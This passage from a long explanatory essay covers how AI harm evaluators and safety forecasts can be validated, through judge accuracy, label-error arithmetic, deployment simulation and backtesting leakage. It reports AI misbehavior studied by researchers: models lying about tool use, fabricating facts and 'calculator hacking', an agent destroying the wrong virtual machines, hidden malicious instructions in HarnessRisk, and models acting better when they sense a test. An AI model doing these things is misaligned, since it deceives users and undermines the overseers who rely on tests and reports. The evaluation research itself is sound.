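The weak point is the word "external". A note recording the result of a coin flip is separate from the coin but contains all the information about how the coin landed, so being external does not guarantee that information is missing. If "external" means that O contains information that I lacks, the theorem assumes its conclusion. Young accepts that others could challenge the proof's assumptions about external reference.

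Young's proposed measurement has a similar problem because it estimates the entropy of harm from how much people disagree about harm labels. If everyone agreed on which 20% of cases were harmful, the entropy would still be 0.72 bits, and a good enough rule could capture all of it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more careful result, a lower bound on how much information a reward function must contain about what people really value for an agent pursuing it to be safe. One of its conditions is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing the value of one reveals nothing about the others. The values of real outcomes are not independent in this way, since a short phrase such as "lost customer records" covers a vast number of harmful states.

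*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also cites a proof from computer science that, if a system is expressive enough, no program can correctly predict for every action, while the system is running, whether the action will do harm. This makes the problem "undecidable" and rules out a perfect yes-or-no check, but an evaluator may still give a useful probability, and an engineer can still count the missing rows on day 30.

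Young does not show that specification is impossible, but the practical worry is sound. In one of Young's examples, a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Two doctors could agree about every medical outcome and still disagree about which choice does less harm, and more outcome data would not resolve their disagreement.

A designer can avoid the dispute by fixing a narrow event H in advance, as Bengio and colleagues do. For the shop, H might be that on day 30 at least one address differs from the backup even though the customer did not change it. An engineer can check this, and nobody can redefine it later. But the validation then covers only H. If the script copied every address to a public web page but left the table intact, the label would be 0, and an evaluator could be perfectly calibrated for H while missing every such leak.

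### How accurate are the judges?

When there are thousands of cases, an AI model often acts as the judge that applies the definition. The evidence available to the judge makes a large difference. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave one judge the record of an agent's actions and messages, and gave another only the environment the agent left behind, with tools to inspect it. Both judges used the same model and the same list of harms.

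In two test environments, a file system and a web browser, the judge with the record found 35 of 66 confirmed harms, or 53%. Together, the two judges found 62, or 94%, counting any case that either one flagged. In one case, the agent had replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, which looked like an ordinary edit in the record. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with human labels, the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%. OS-Harm's human labelers worked from the record, which probably favored the judge that did the same.

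Neither source of evidence is enough alone. Of the 127 harms, 33 showed up only in the environment, 10 showed up only in the record, and both judges missed 18. One of those 18 was a deleted file, which the judge inspecting the environment could not distinguish from one that had never existed. The 94% excludes cases where either judge gave no verdict, and the judge inspecting the environment gave none in 26 of 75 browser cases.

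Giving a single judge both kinds of evidence worked no better than combining two separate verdicts. On OS-Harm, a judge with both the record and the tools made about half as many tool calls as one with only the tools. The record can also mislead a judge. The judge with the record caught 4 of 6 harms, but only 1 of 6 when the task came with a statement that the action was authorized, although the agent had done the same thing. The judge inspecting the environment caught all six both times. Six cases are too few to establish the size of this effect.

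*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents resist malicious instructions hidden in their working materials. GPT-5.4 labeled each run, with access to both the record and the changes to the environment. The researchers compared two of its four labels with fixed computer checks and the other two with human labelers' judgments.

| What the judge decided | Compared with | Runs | Agreement | Kappa |
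|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete its task? | Computer checks | 360 | 92.5% | 0.83 |
| Did the attack succeed? | Computer checks | 360 | 89.7% | 0.77 |
| Did the attack leave a lasting effect? | Human labelers | 300 | 84.3% | 0.65 |
| Did the agent point out the risk? | Human labelers | 300 | 85.7% | 0.69 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It matters when harm is rare. If 2% of cases are harmful, a judge that always answers "no harm" agrees with the truth 98% of the time, but its kappa is zero. In *HarnessRisk*, attacks succeeded in 13% to 81% of runs, depending on the system. A judge that is wrong about one run in ten can roughly measure rates in this range, but not a rate of 2%.

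Fixed computer checks can be wrong too. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) audited VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks robot-control models partly by safety. One of its checks adds a penalty if an object falls. When Jiang ran an older version of this check with a robot that never moved, it still recorded 87% of teapots as fallen, along with every object in another group of tests. In that group, the software had stored a starting height about 7 cm too high, so every object seemed to have dropped.

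The older version charged this penalty only when the robot completed its task, so more capable models looked less safe. Jiang scored the same recorded runs of two models with both versions of the software, and the two versions ranked the models in opposite orders. Of the 30 leaderboard entries, 26 have scores compatible with the faulty version. The shop could run a test like the one with the motionless robot by doing its day-30 inspection on a table that no script had touched, where any harm it found would be a false alarm.

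### What label errors do to calibration

Suppose an evaluator gives each of 1,000 changes a 2% chance of harm and is exactly right, so 20 of them do harm. The shop labels the outcomes using judges with the same error rates as Setia and colleagues' judges on OS-Harm. There, the judge given the record wrongly flagged 6 of 86 harmless cases, and the two judges combined wrongly flagged 15.

| Expected result for 1,000 changes | Judge with the record | Either judge |
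|---|---|---|
| Real harms found, out of 20 | 13.4 | 15.4 |
| False alarms, out of 980 | 68.4 | 170.9 |
| Total labeled harmful | 81.8 | 186.3 |
| Apparent rate of harm | 8.2% | 18.6% |

The evaluator is perfectly calibrated, yet it seems to understate the risk by a factor of four or nine. The combined judges find more of the real harms, but they distort the rate more because they also wrongly flag more harmless changes, which outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1. These labels also distort the Brier score, which would be better for an evaluator that answered 8% every time than for the one that correctly answered 2%.

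In general, if q is the true rate of harm, s the share of harms that the judge finds and f its false-alarm rate, the apparent rate is

m = s × q + f × (1 − q)

A checker who knows s and f can solve this for the true rate: q = (m − f)/(s − f). For the judge with the record, this turns 8.2% back into 2%. But 6 false alarms in 86 cases are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 3% to 14%. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the corrected rate of harm would be about 8%, and with one above 8.2% it would be negative. The correction is therefore useless here unless the shop first tests the judge on many more harmless cases.

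It would be more practical for an engineer to recheck the 82 or so changes that the judge with the record flagged. That would remove the false alarms and leave about 13 real harms, an apparent rate of 1.3%. The evaluator would now seem to overstate the risk, because the judge missed about seven harms among the other 918 changes. Those are much harder to find, because rechecking a random 100 of the 918 would turn up, on average, fewer than one of them.

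## Scoring predictions after deployment

Once the online shop has agreed on how to label outcomes, it can score its evaluator on real use. The arithmetic is short, and most of the work in retroactive validation comes before any script runs, because almost any choice left open until the outcomes are known can improve the score without improving the evaluator.

### Fixing the terms in advance

Suppose the shop expects its coding agent to run about 2,000 scripts on the customer database next month, and the evaluator will give each one a probability of harm. The shop would proceed as follows:

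1. It writes down the harm event, the horizon and the cases that count. Otherwise somebody could later drop an awkward case as unforeseeable, or as not really a database script.
2. It freezes the grader, meaning the judge that will assign the harm labels, along with its instructions and the evidence it sees. If the shop replaced the grader halfway through, a change in the harm rate might come only from the replacement.
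3. It chooses a score and a simple rival forecast, such as last month's harm rate. Given several scores to choose from afterward, one of them will usually flatter the evaluator, and without a rival nobody can tell whether a good score took any skill.
4. It stores every prediction with its date, in a place that the evaluator's developers cannot edit. This guards against hindsight.
5. The scripts run, and the shop keeps records of all of them or of a random sample. If it looked only at scripts that drew complaints, it would miss the quiet harms and get the overall rate wrong.
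6. When the horizon has passed, the frozen grader labels the outcomes. Somebody also searches for kinds of harm that were not on the list, because good predictions of the listed harms are no evidence about the others.
7. The shop calculates the scores and reports all of them, misses included.

A first check compares the number of harms with the sum of the predicted probabilities. If the 2,000 probabilities add up to 24, the shop should expect about 24 harms. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of the number of harms is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the scripts, which is slightly under 24, so the standard deviation is just under 5. A count of 37 would be more than two and a half standard deviations above the expected number, which is strong evidence that the evaluator understates the risk. If several harms share a cause, such as a failing disk, the true spread is wider and the evidence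 is weaker. The total can also be correct because errors in individual predictions cancel out, so the shop would repeat the check within bands of similar predictions and also calculate the average Brier or logarithmic score.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has followed most of these steps with ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave and then measured how often it did.

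Deployment simulation starts from real conversations with an older model. The researchers pick a user's message at random, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions, decides whether the reply shows a particular kind of misbehavior. If it flags 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast for real use is 25 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader reads a sample of the new model's real replies.

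Most safety tests use prompts that testers wrote or selected because they are difficult. Failures on these prompts show a model's weak points, but they don't directly give its failure rate in ordinary use. Simulation gives that rate directly, provided that people use the new model much as they used the old one.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers removed identifying details and included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the results don't extend to those.

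The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern content, such as hate, sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. Another is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1.

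Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers preregistered three hypotheses, which means that they filed them in a public registry together with the forecasts and the scoring method:

- Simulation forecasts the rates better than assuming that each stays where it was with GPT-5.2.
- Simulation forecasts them better than Challenging Prompts, a set of tests built from real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved.
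- No new kind of misaligned behavior occurs in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies.

For the first two, they averaged the logarithmic score over the real replies. This score can be infinite when a forecast is exactly zero, so they added half a case to each count, which turned K flags in N simulated replies into a forecast of (K + ½)/(N + 1).

Results from Challenging Prompts took more work to convert into forecasts, because a failure rate on hard prompts does not directly predict the rate on ordinary ones. For each category, the researchers fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the test results and real rates of three earlier models, which is very few points for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and simulation had predicted 12.0.

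The timing was slightly less strict than the procedure requires. The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, more than three weeks after the last conversation that would determine the outcomes. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. A registry can prove when a forecast was filed, but not what the forecaster had already seen, so forecasts made after the event require more trust.

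### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Some of the forecasts were remarkably accurate and others were badly wrong, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
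| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the forecast was for a steep fall and was too low by a factor of 21.

The data did not support the first hypothesis. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average. To test against chance, the researchers treated the two forecasts as interchangeable and flipped the signs of the categories' score differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. Simulation did at least as well in 66% of these combinations as in the actual data (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it beat the old rates overall.

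Three categories largely determined this result, because common behaviors carry the most weight in the average score. Simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, and it also did worse on calculator hacking. Simulation had come out ahead in an earlier version of the analysis, but only because the team had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting that number raised p from 0.20 to 0.66.

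Simulation did better than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine comparable categories (p = 0.047). The researchers had again found a mistake, this time in the baseline, and fixed it after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory. Only the March 6 forecasts could have informed the release, and they did not convincingly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

The third hypothesis fared better, because an automated audit of the real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behavior. A behavior that occurred in 0.003% of replies would appear about 20 times in 700,000, and almost certainly at least ten times. But the conclusion assumes that the audit detects every behavior that appears ten times. The main evidence for this is a single success on old data, when the audit found calculator hacking, a relatively common behavior, in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

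### Direction and correlation

Two other results look much stronger. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation correctly predicted the direction in 92% of the cases that both methods covered, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers worked out the other nine in retrospect. The two methods disagreed in five cases, and simulation was right in all five. However, three of those five concerned extremism, where no model had failed a single test prompt, so Challenging Prompts could not predict a change in either direction.

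Looking only at rates that changed also puts the assumption of unchanged rates at a disadvantage, since it must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every such case. Nobody knows at the time of release which rates will change that much, so a company would want to know whether to believe a forecast of change. In eight of the 20 categories, the simulation forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of the eight. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was for a fall, but the rate rose.

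The study judged the direction of change by comparing the new model's simulation with a simulation of the old model, which removes part of this error. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Both are well below the real rates, but the difference between them is small, as was the real change.

GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, so any forecast that separates common behaviors from rare ones will correlate strongly with them. The correlation, calculated from the published rates for the 20 categories, is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates unchanged. Their typical errors are also similar. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the simulation forecasts, and the unchanged rates were off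 by about as much for GPT-5.4.

The case for simulation is that it can predict large changes, such as the tripling of lies about tools, which no forecast based on old rates could have predicted. But it can also miss changes of that size, as it did with calculator hacking.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because people hold different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated setting differs from the real one. To separate the two causes, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own real conversations. The total error is then a product:

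forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate with new openings) × (rate with new openings ÷ real rate)

The first factor reflects only the change in conversations, because the model and the simulated setting are the same in both of its rates. The second reflects only the setting. The two can cancel out, so if the old conversations halved a rate and the simulated setting doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by accident.

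In the worst forecasts, most of the error came from differences between the test setting and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the real setting would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. They suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's own, and they have since addressed this. Using old conversations added less error than one might expect, although the rates drifted. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but it suggests that the most recent conversations make the best openings.

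Before a release, a developer can test the simulation setting by simulating the model already in use on that model's own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 for its next forecasts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in July, reports that simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Chance could explain most of the differences for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behavior.

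The same document shows how easily a change in method can prevent validation. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for GPT-5.5 on the day of the model's release and warned that some had significant biases. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. The change was sensible because the old simulation had known faults. But to score the April forecasts, OpenAI would also have had to keep the old measurements running until the outcomes were known.

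### Agents that use tools

A reply in ChatGPT is mostly text, whereas a coding agent reads files, runs commands and changes things on other machines. Replaying the shop's script from last month would require the database as it was then. Giving an unreleased agent the live database would be worse, because the test could destroy the customer records.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. When the agent ran a command, the second model made up a plausible response. To measure realism, they showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. When the simulator had no aids, the third model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. Giving the simulator the original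 record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% that a perfect imitation would score.

A realistic simulation can still give an inaccurate forecast. The closest thing to a test of accuracy involved GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Simulation predicted that it would take severe misaligned actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. In one case, a user had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work.

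This is the kind of harm the shop fears, so the agreement is encouraging. But the agreement is on the size of an increase, not on the rate. Some of the openings also came from staff use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast already drew on the kind of use it was meant to predict.

### Evaluation awareness

Any forecast based on tests assumes that the model will behave the same way after deployment. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens this assumption. If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, forecasts based on its tests will underestimate harm, and retroactive validation may give the first sign of the problem.

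Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether each conversation was a test. The copy recognized 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, many of them from users who seem to have been trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, nearly the same rate as for real ones.

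That experiment measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, which it may not do unprompted. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it had thought about being tested for alignment. They found such signs in 1.2% to 26.8% of replies in alignment tests, depending on the type of test, but in only 0.018% of real replies. Reasoning about oversight in general appeared in 62% to 76% of replies in alignment tests and 0.12% of real replies. On all three measures, the rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

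Real conversations can also look like tests to a model. A commenter on a forum post about the study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that failing tools and unexpected file changes make models suspect they are being tested in real use as well as in simulation.

The resemblance is weaker with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 Codex tasks, in which a monitor flagged severe misaligned behavior 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference may overstate the improvement, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models.

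OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement. The improvement could still come from awareness that the models did not state, and OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than earlier models had. Apollo Research, a safety organization that tested the model in other environments, found stated awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

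Comparing the forecasts for GPT-6 Astra with its behavior in real use would help show whether the model behaves well only when it suspects a test. If it does, its rates of bad behavior should be higher in real use than in simulation, and the gap should be widest in the kinds of task that most often make it suspect a test.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's recent conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the study, but they can use WildChat instead. This is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues had three new models reply to the openings of 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The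 WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the higher rate in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behavior that occurs in one reply in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, but not to detect that a rate has doubled. The old conversations could still bring out new faults. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, although the behavior did not exist when people wrote those messages.

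The six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, had forecast errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably dominate this figure, because the mean error over all the misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. The weakness is unsurprising, because the sampled conversations rarely gave a model a long piece of work to misreport. About two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

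Another obstacle for outsiders is that companies usually hide a model's full reasoning, which the grader relies on to detect some kinds of dishonesty. Without the reasoning, the mean error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 for misalignment, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order almost matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models for serious misbehavior in invented conversations. They suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also shows up in serious cases, or that ordinary failings may account for much of Petri's overall score. Real rates could help decide between these explanations, but OpenAI has them only for its own models.

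### Rates, harms and single cases

The study validated forecasts of how often a grader would flag replies across many conversations. The same grader supplied both the forecast and the outcome, so mistakes it makes equally often in simulation and in real use do not affect the score. The method also cannot measure behaviors too rare for the sample, which according to OpenAI are those that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

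A flagged reply also does not necessarily cause harm. One user may ignore dangerous instructions, while another may lose a month's work because the model falsely claimed to have checked the backups. To validate a forecast of harm, somebody has to find out what happened to the people affected.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which good test results did not carry over to real use. One case, the Epic Sepsis Model, is close to a harm evaluator in the strict sense. Many hospitals used it to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal validation, but when researchers compared its warnings with patients' outcomes, they found that it had missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose their cases to illustrate such failures, so the collection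 can't show how common they are, but it does show that success on a developer's own measure is a poor substitute for checking the outcome that matters.

A correct overall rate also does not show the risk in each case. A guardrail cannot use a forecast of 63 harassing replies per 100,000 to identify which conversations are dangerous, just as it was impossible to identify the dangerous database changes when the evaluator gave every change the same 2% risk.

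In principle, simulation could also produce probabilities for single cases. If the new model replied to the same opening many times, the share of flagged replies would estimate the risk for that opening, and a checker could score that estimate against the label of the real reply. But an opening with a risk of 0.003% would produce about one flag in 33,000 replies, so the method would be practical only for openings that already look dangerous.

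## Testing on past cases

An evaluator that predicts harm within a year can't be scored on new cases until a year has passed. A backtest avoids the wait by using past cases whose outcomes are already known. The online shop could take scripts that its coding agent ran eighteen months ago, give the evaluator each request, script and backup report as they stood at the time, and score its answers against the recorded harm labels. In the deployment simulation study, the researchers made some of their forecasts this way, for models that were already in use.

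The score is meaningful only if the evaluator has only information that was available on the forecast date. Hiding the recorded outcome is easy, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the outcome can still reach a language model through search results, training data or the choice of questions.

### Three leaks

In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester who uses this question in 2025 reveals the answer, because the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, and the question could have a known answer by 2025 only if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another.

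The shop could easily make the same mistake by backtesting a one-year prediction on scripts from six months ago. The only settled cases would be those in which harm has already occurred, because nobody can yet enter a 0 for the others. The shop can avoid this by using only scripts at least a year old, since either answer could be known for them by now.

The second leak affects evaluators that can search the web. Testers usually restrict the search to pages from before a certain date, but websites change old pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, retrieving about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer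 outright. One question, dated November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

The leaks greatly improved the model's scores. On 93 questions where the search had turned up the answer, the model's Brier score was 0.108 when it read pages with serious leaks and 0.242 when it read only clean ones. Without any pages it scored 0.244, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching in this experiment came from the leaks. For the shop, a similar leak would be a support ticket that an engineer opened before the script ran and edited afterward to mention the missing addresses. The shop needs copies of its records saved before the script ran, because a filter on creation date would let that ticket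 through.

Even pages that have not changed since the cutoff date can reveal later events if today's search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only with the pandemic.

The third leak is in the model itself. A language model is trained on text up to a cutoff date, and if that text reports the outcome, the model may reproduce it instead of predicting it. Developers publish cutoff dates, but these are approximate. A version of GPT-4o responded that its cutoff was October 2023 and that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the correct date of their meeting, November 15. Paleka and colleagues add that the answer might have been a guess,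 because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October.

Telling a model to ignore later knowledge does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what they could have known before January 2023. The models still did better on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on later ones, and the instruction removed only about half of the gap. Their written reasoning was little help in detecting the leak. In an audit, the models trained specifically to reason appeared to follow the instruction in 98.8% of their explanations, yet their remaining gap was larger than that of the other models.

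### Memory or recent knowledge

Li and colleagues' result depends on comparing scores before and after a training cutoff, which is also the usual check for memorized answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, August 2026) showed that this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so none of the models could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of their questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale, after adjusting for how well human forecasters had done on the same questions.

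The likely reason is recency. A model trained on data up to December has more relevant information about January than about June, so its forecasts get worse with distance from the cutoff even if it has memorized nothing. Recency and memorization both make forecasts more accurate on older questions.

Suppose an evaluator has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Without memorized answers, it might still have scored 0.15 on the earlier questions, in which case recency would explain the whole difference, or it might have scored 0.20 or worse. Zhang and Stadie prove that the two scores alone are compatible with any memorization-free score from 0.15 to 1 on the earlier questions, and that adding more questions does not narrow this range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff would not rule out memorization either, because it could be making up for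 weaker forecasting on the earlier questions.

To separate the two, a tester needs outside information, such as the scores of a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. If that model's score worsens from 0.19 on the earlier questions to 0.21 on the later ones, memorization did not cause the 0.02 change. The first evaluator's score worsened by 0.05, so the remaining 0.03 is the estimated benefit of memorized answers, and its adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. This assumes that, without leakage, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. An old, weak model is a poor choice for the comparison because it makes little use of recent knowledge, so the first evaluator's benefit from that knowledge would be counted as memorization.

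The other source of evidence about leakage is the model's training cutoff date, if the tester knows it accurately. The model's recent knowledge should fade gradually, but memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance there suggests leakage. The size of the drop measures leakage only near the cutoff and isn't enough by itself to adjust the score for the whole test.

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on a leak they created deliberately. They trained two copies of one model on invented news stories that were the same except that only one copy's stories stated the outcomes. The benefit of having read the outcomes rose with the number of stories per question, from about zero with no stories to 0.063 with 64. The drop at the cutoff was 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. But the true average benefit per question was only 0.024, so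 a tester who treated the drop as the size of the leak would have overcorrected.

They then tested models in actual use. Five that had looked suspicious under the usual check showed no significant leakage after the adjustment, although the tests could have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. They did find a drop of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff when they compared its scores with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. This is good evidence of some leakage in GPT-5.5, provided the published cutoff is accurate to within about a month.

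A faint memory can be enough to distort a score. If it moves a forecast a fraction w of the way toward the true outcome, the remaining error is 1 − w times as large, and the squared error falls by a share of

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

For example, suppose that without leakage the evaluator would have given a 2% probability of harm to a script that went on to do harm. If memory of the outcome moves its estimate halfway to the truth, to 51%, its Brier score for the case falls from 0.9604 to 0.2401, a reduction of 75%. For a harmless script rated at 2%, the score is already 0.0004, so memory can barely improve it. Leakage therefore improves the score most on surprising harms, the cases where an organization would most want to know whether its evaluator works.

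### Cases from incident databases

Past cases can come from public databases of AI incidents, which describe real harms, often in detail, such as the deletion of PocketOS's production database. These databases include only cases where harm occurred, which limits what a backtest on them can measure.

The discriminating evaluator from the earlier example rated 200 of 10,000 database changes at 51% and the rest at 1%. A second evaluator gives the 200 harmful changes the same ratings as the first, but also rates half of the harmless changes at 51%.

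| | Discriminating | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes rated 51% | 102 of 200 | 102 of 200 |
| Brier score on the harmful changes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Harmless changes rated 51% | 98 of 9,800 | 4,898 of 9,800 |
| Share of changes rated 51% that did harm | 51% | 2% |
| Brier score on all 10,000 changes | 0.0147 | 0.1395 |

An incident database contains only the 200 harmful changes, so a tester who relied on it could fill in only the first two rows, where the evaluators have identical results. Yet the nervous evaluator would be useless, because a guardrail that used it with a threshold of 50% would block about half of the agent's work. An evaluator that returned 100% for every change would do better than both on the database, with a perfect Brier score of 0.

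Calibration measured on the database is also misleading. The discriminating evaluator is perfectly calibrated on all 10,000 changes, but every change in the database that it rated at 1% ended in harm. A developer who tried to correct this apparent fault would train the evaluator to predict harm every time.

The shop can repair much of this by adding harmless changes, if it draws them at random from the same work. If it adds 200, it can expect two of them to be rated at 51%, a false-alarm rate of 1%. But half of the cases are now harmful, instead of the actual 2%, so 102 of the 104 changes rated at 51% did harm. Each harmless change in the sample stands for 49 in the full set, so the corrected share of these changes that did harm is 102/(102 + 2 × 49), or 51%. The sample is small, however, and if by chance it contained five false alarms instead of two, the same calculation would give 29%.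 The correction also requires the overall rate of harm, which the shop has to get from its own logs because an incident database does not contain it.

Even the detection rate of 102 in 200 applies only to harms that somebody noticed and reported. The reports can also reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues found that questions made from news stories are often too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Similarly, an incident report focuses on the command that did the damage, which may have been among fifty routine ones in the original request. The tester should therefore rebuild the evaluator's input from logs made before the harm. Well-known incidents also get a lot of press, so they are among the cases a model is most likely to have seen in training.

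### From short horizons to long ones

Even if the shop has avoided all these problems and its evaluator does well on resolved cases, that success may not carry over to harms that are years away, which include many of the ones people most want to predict.

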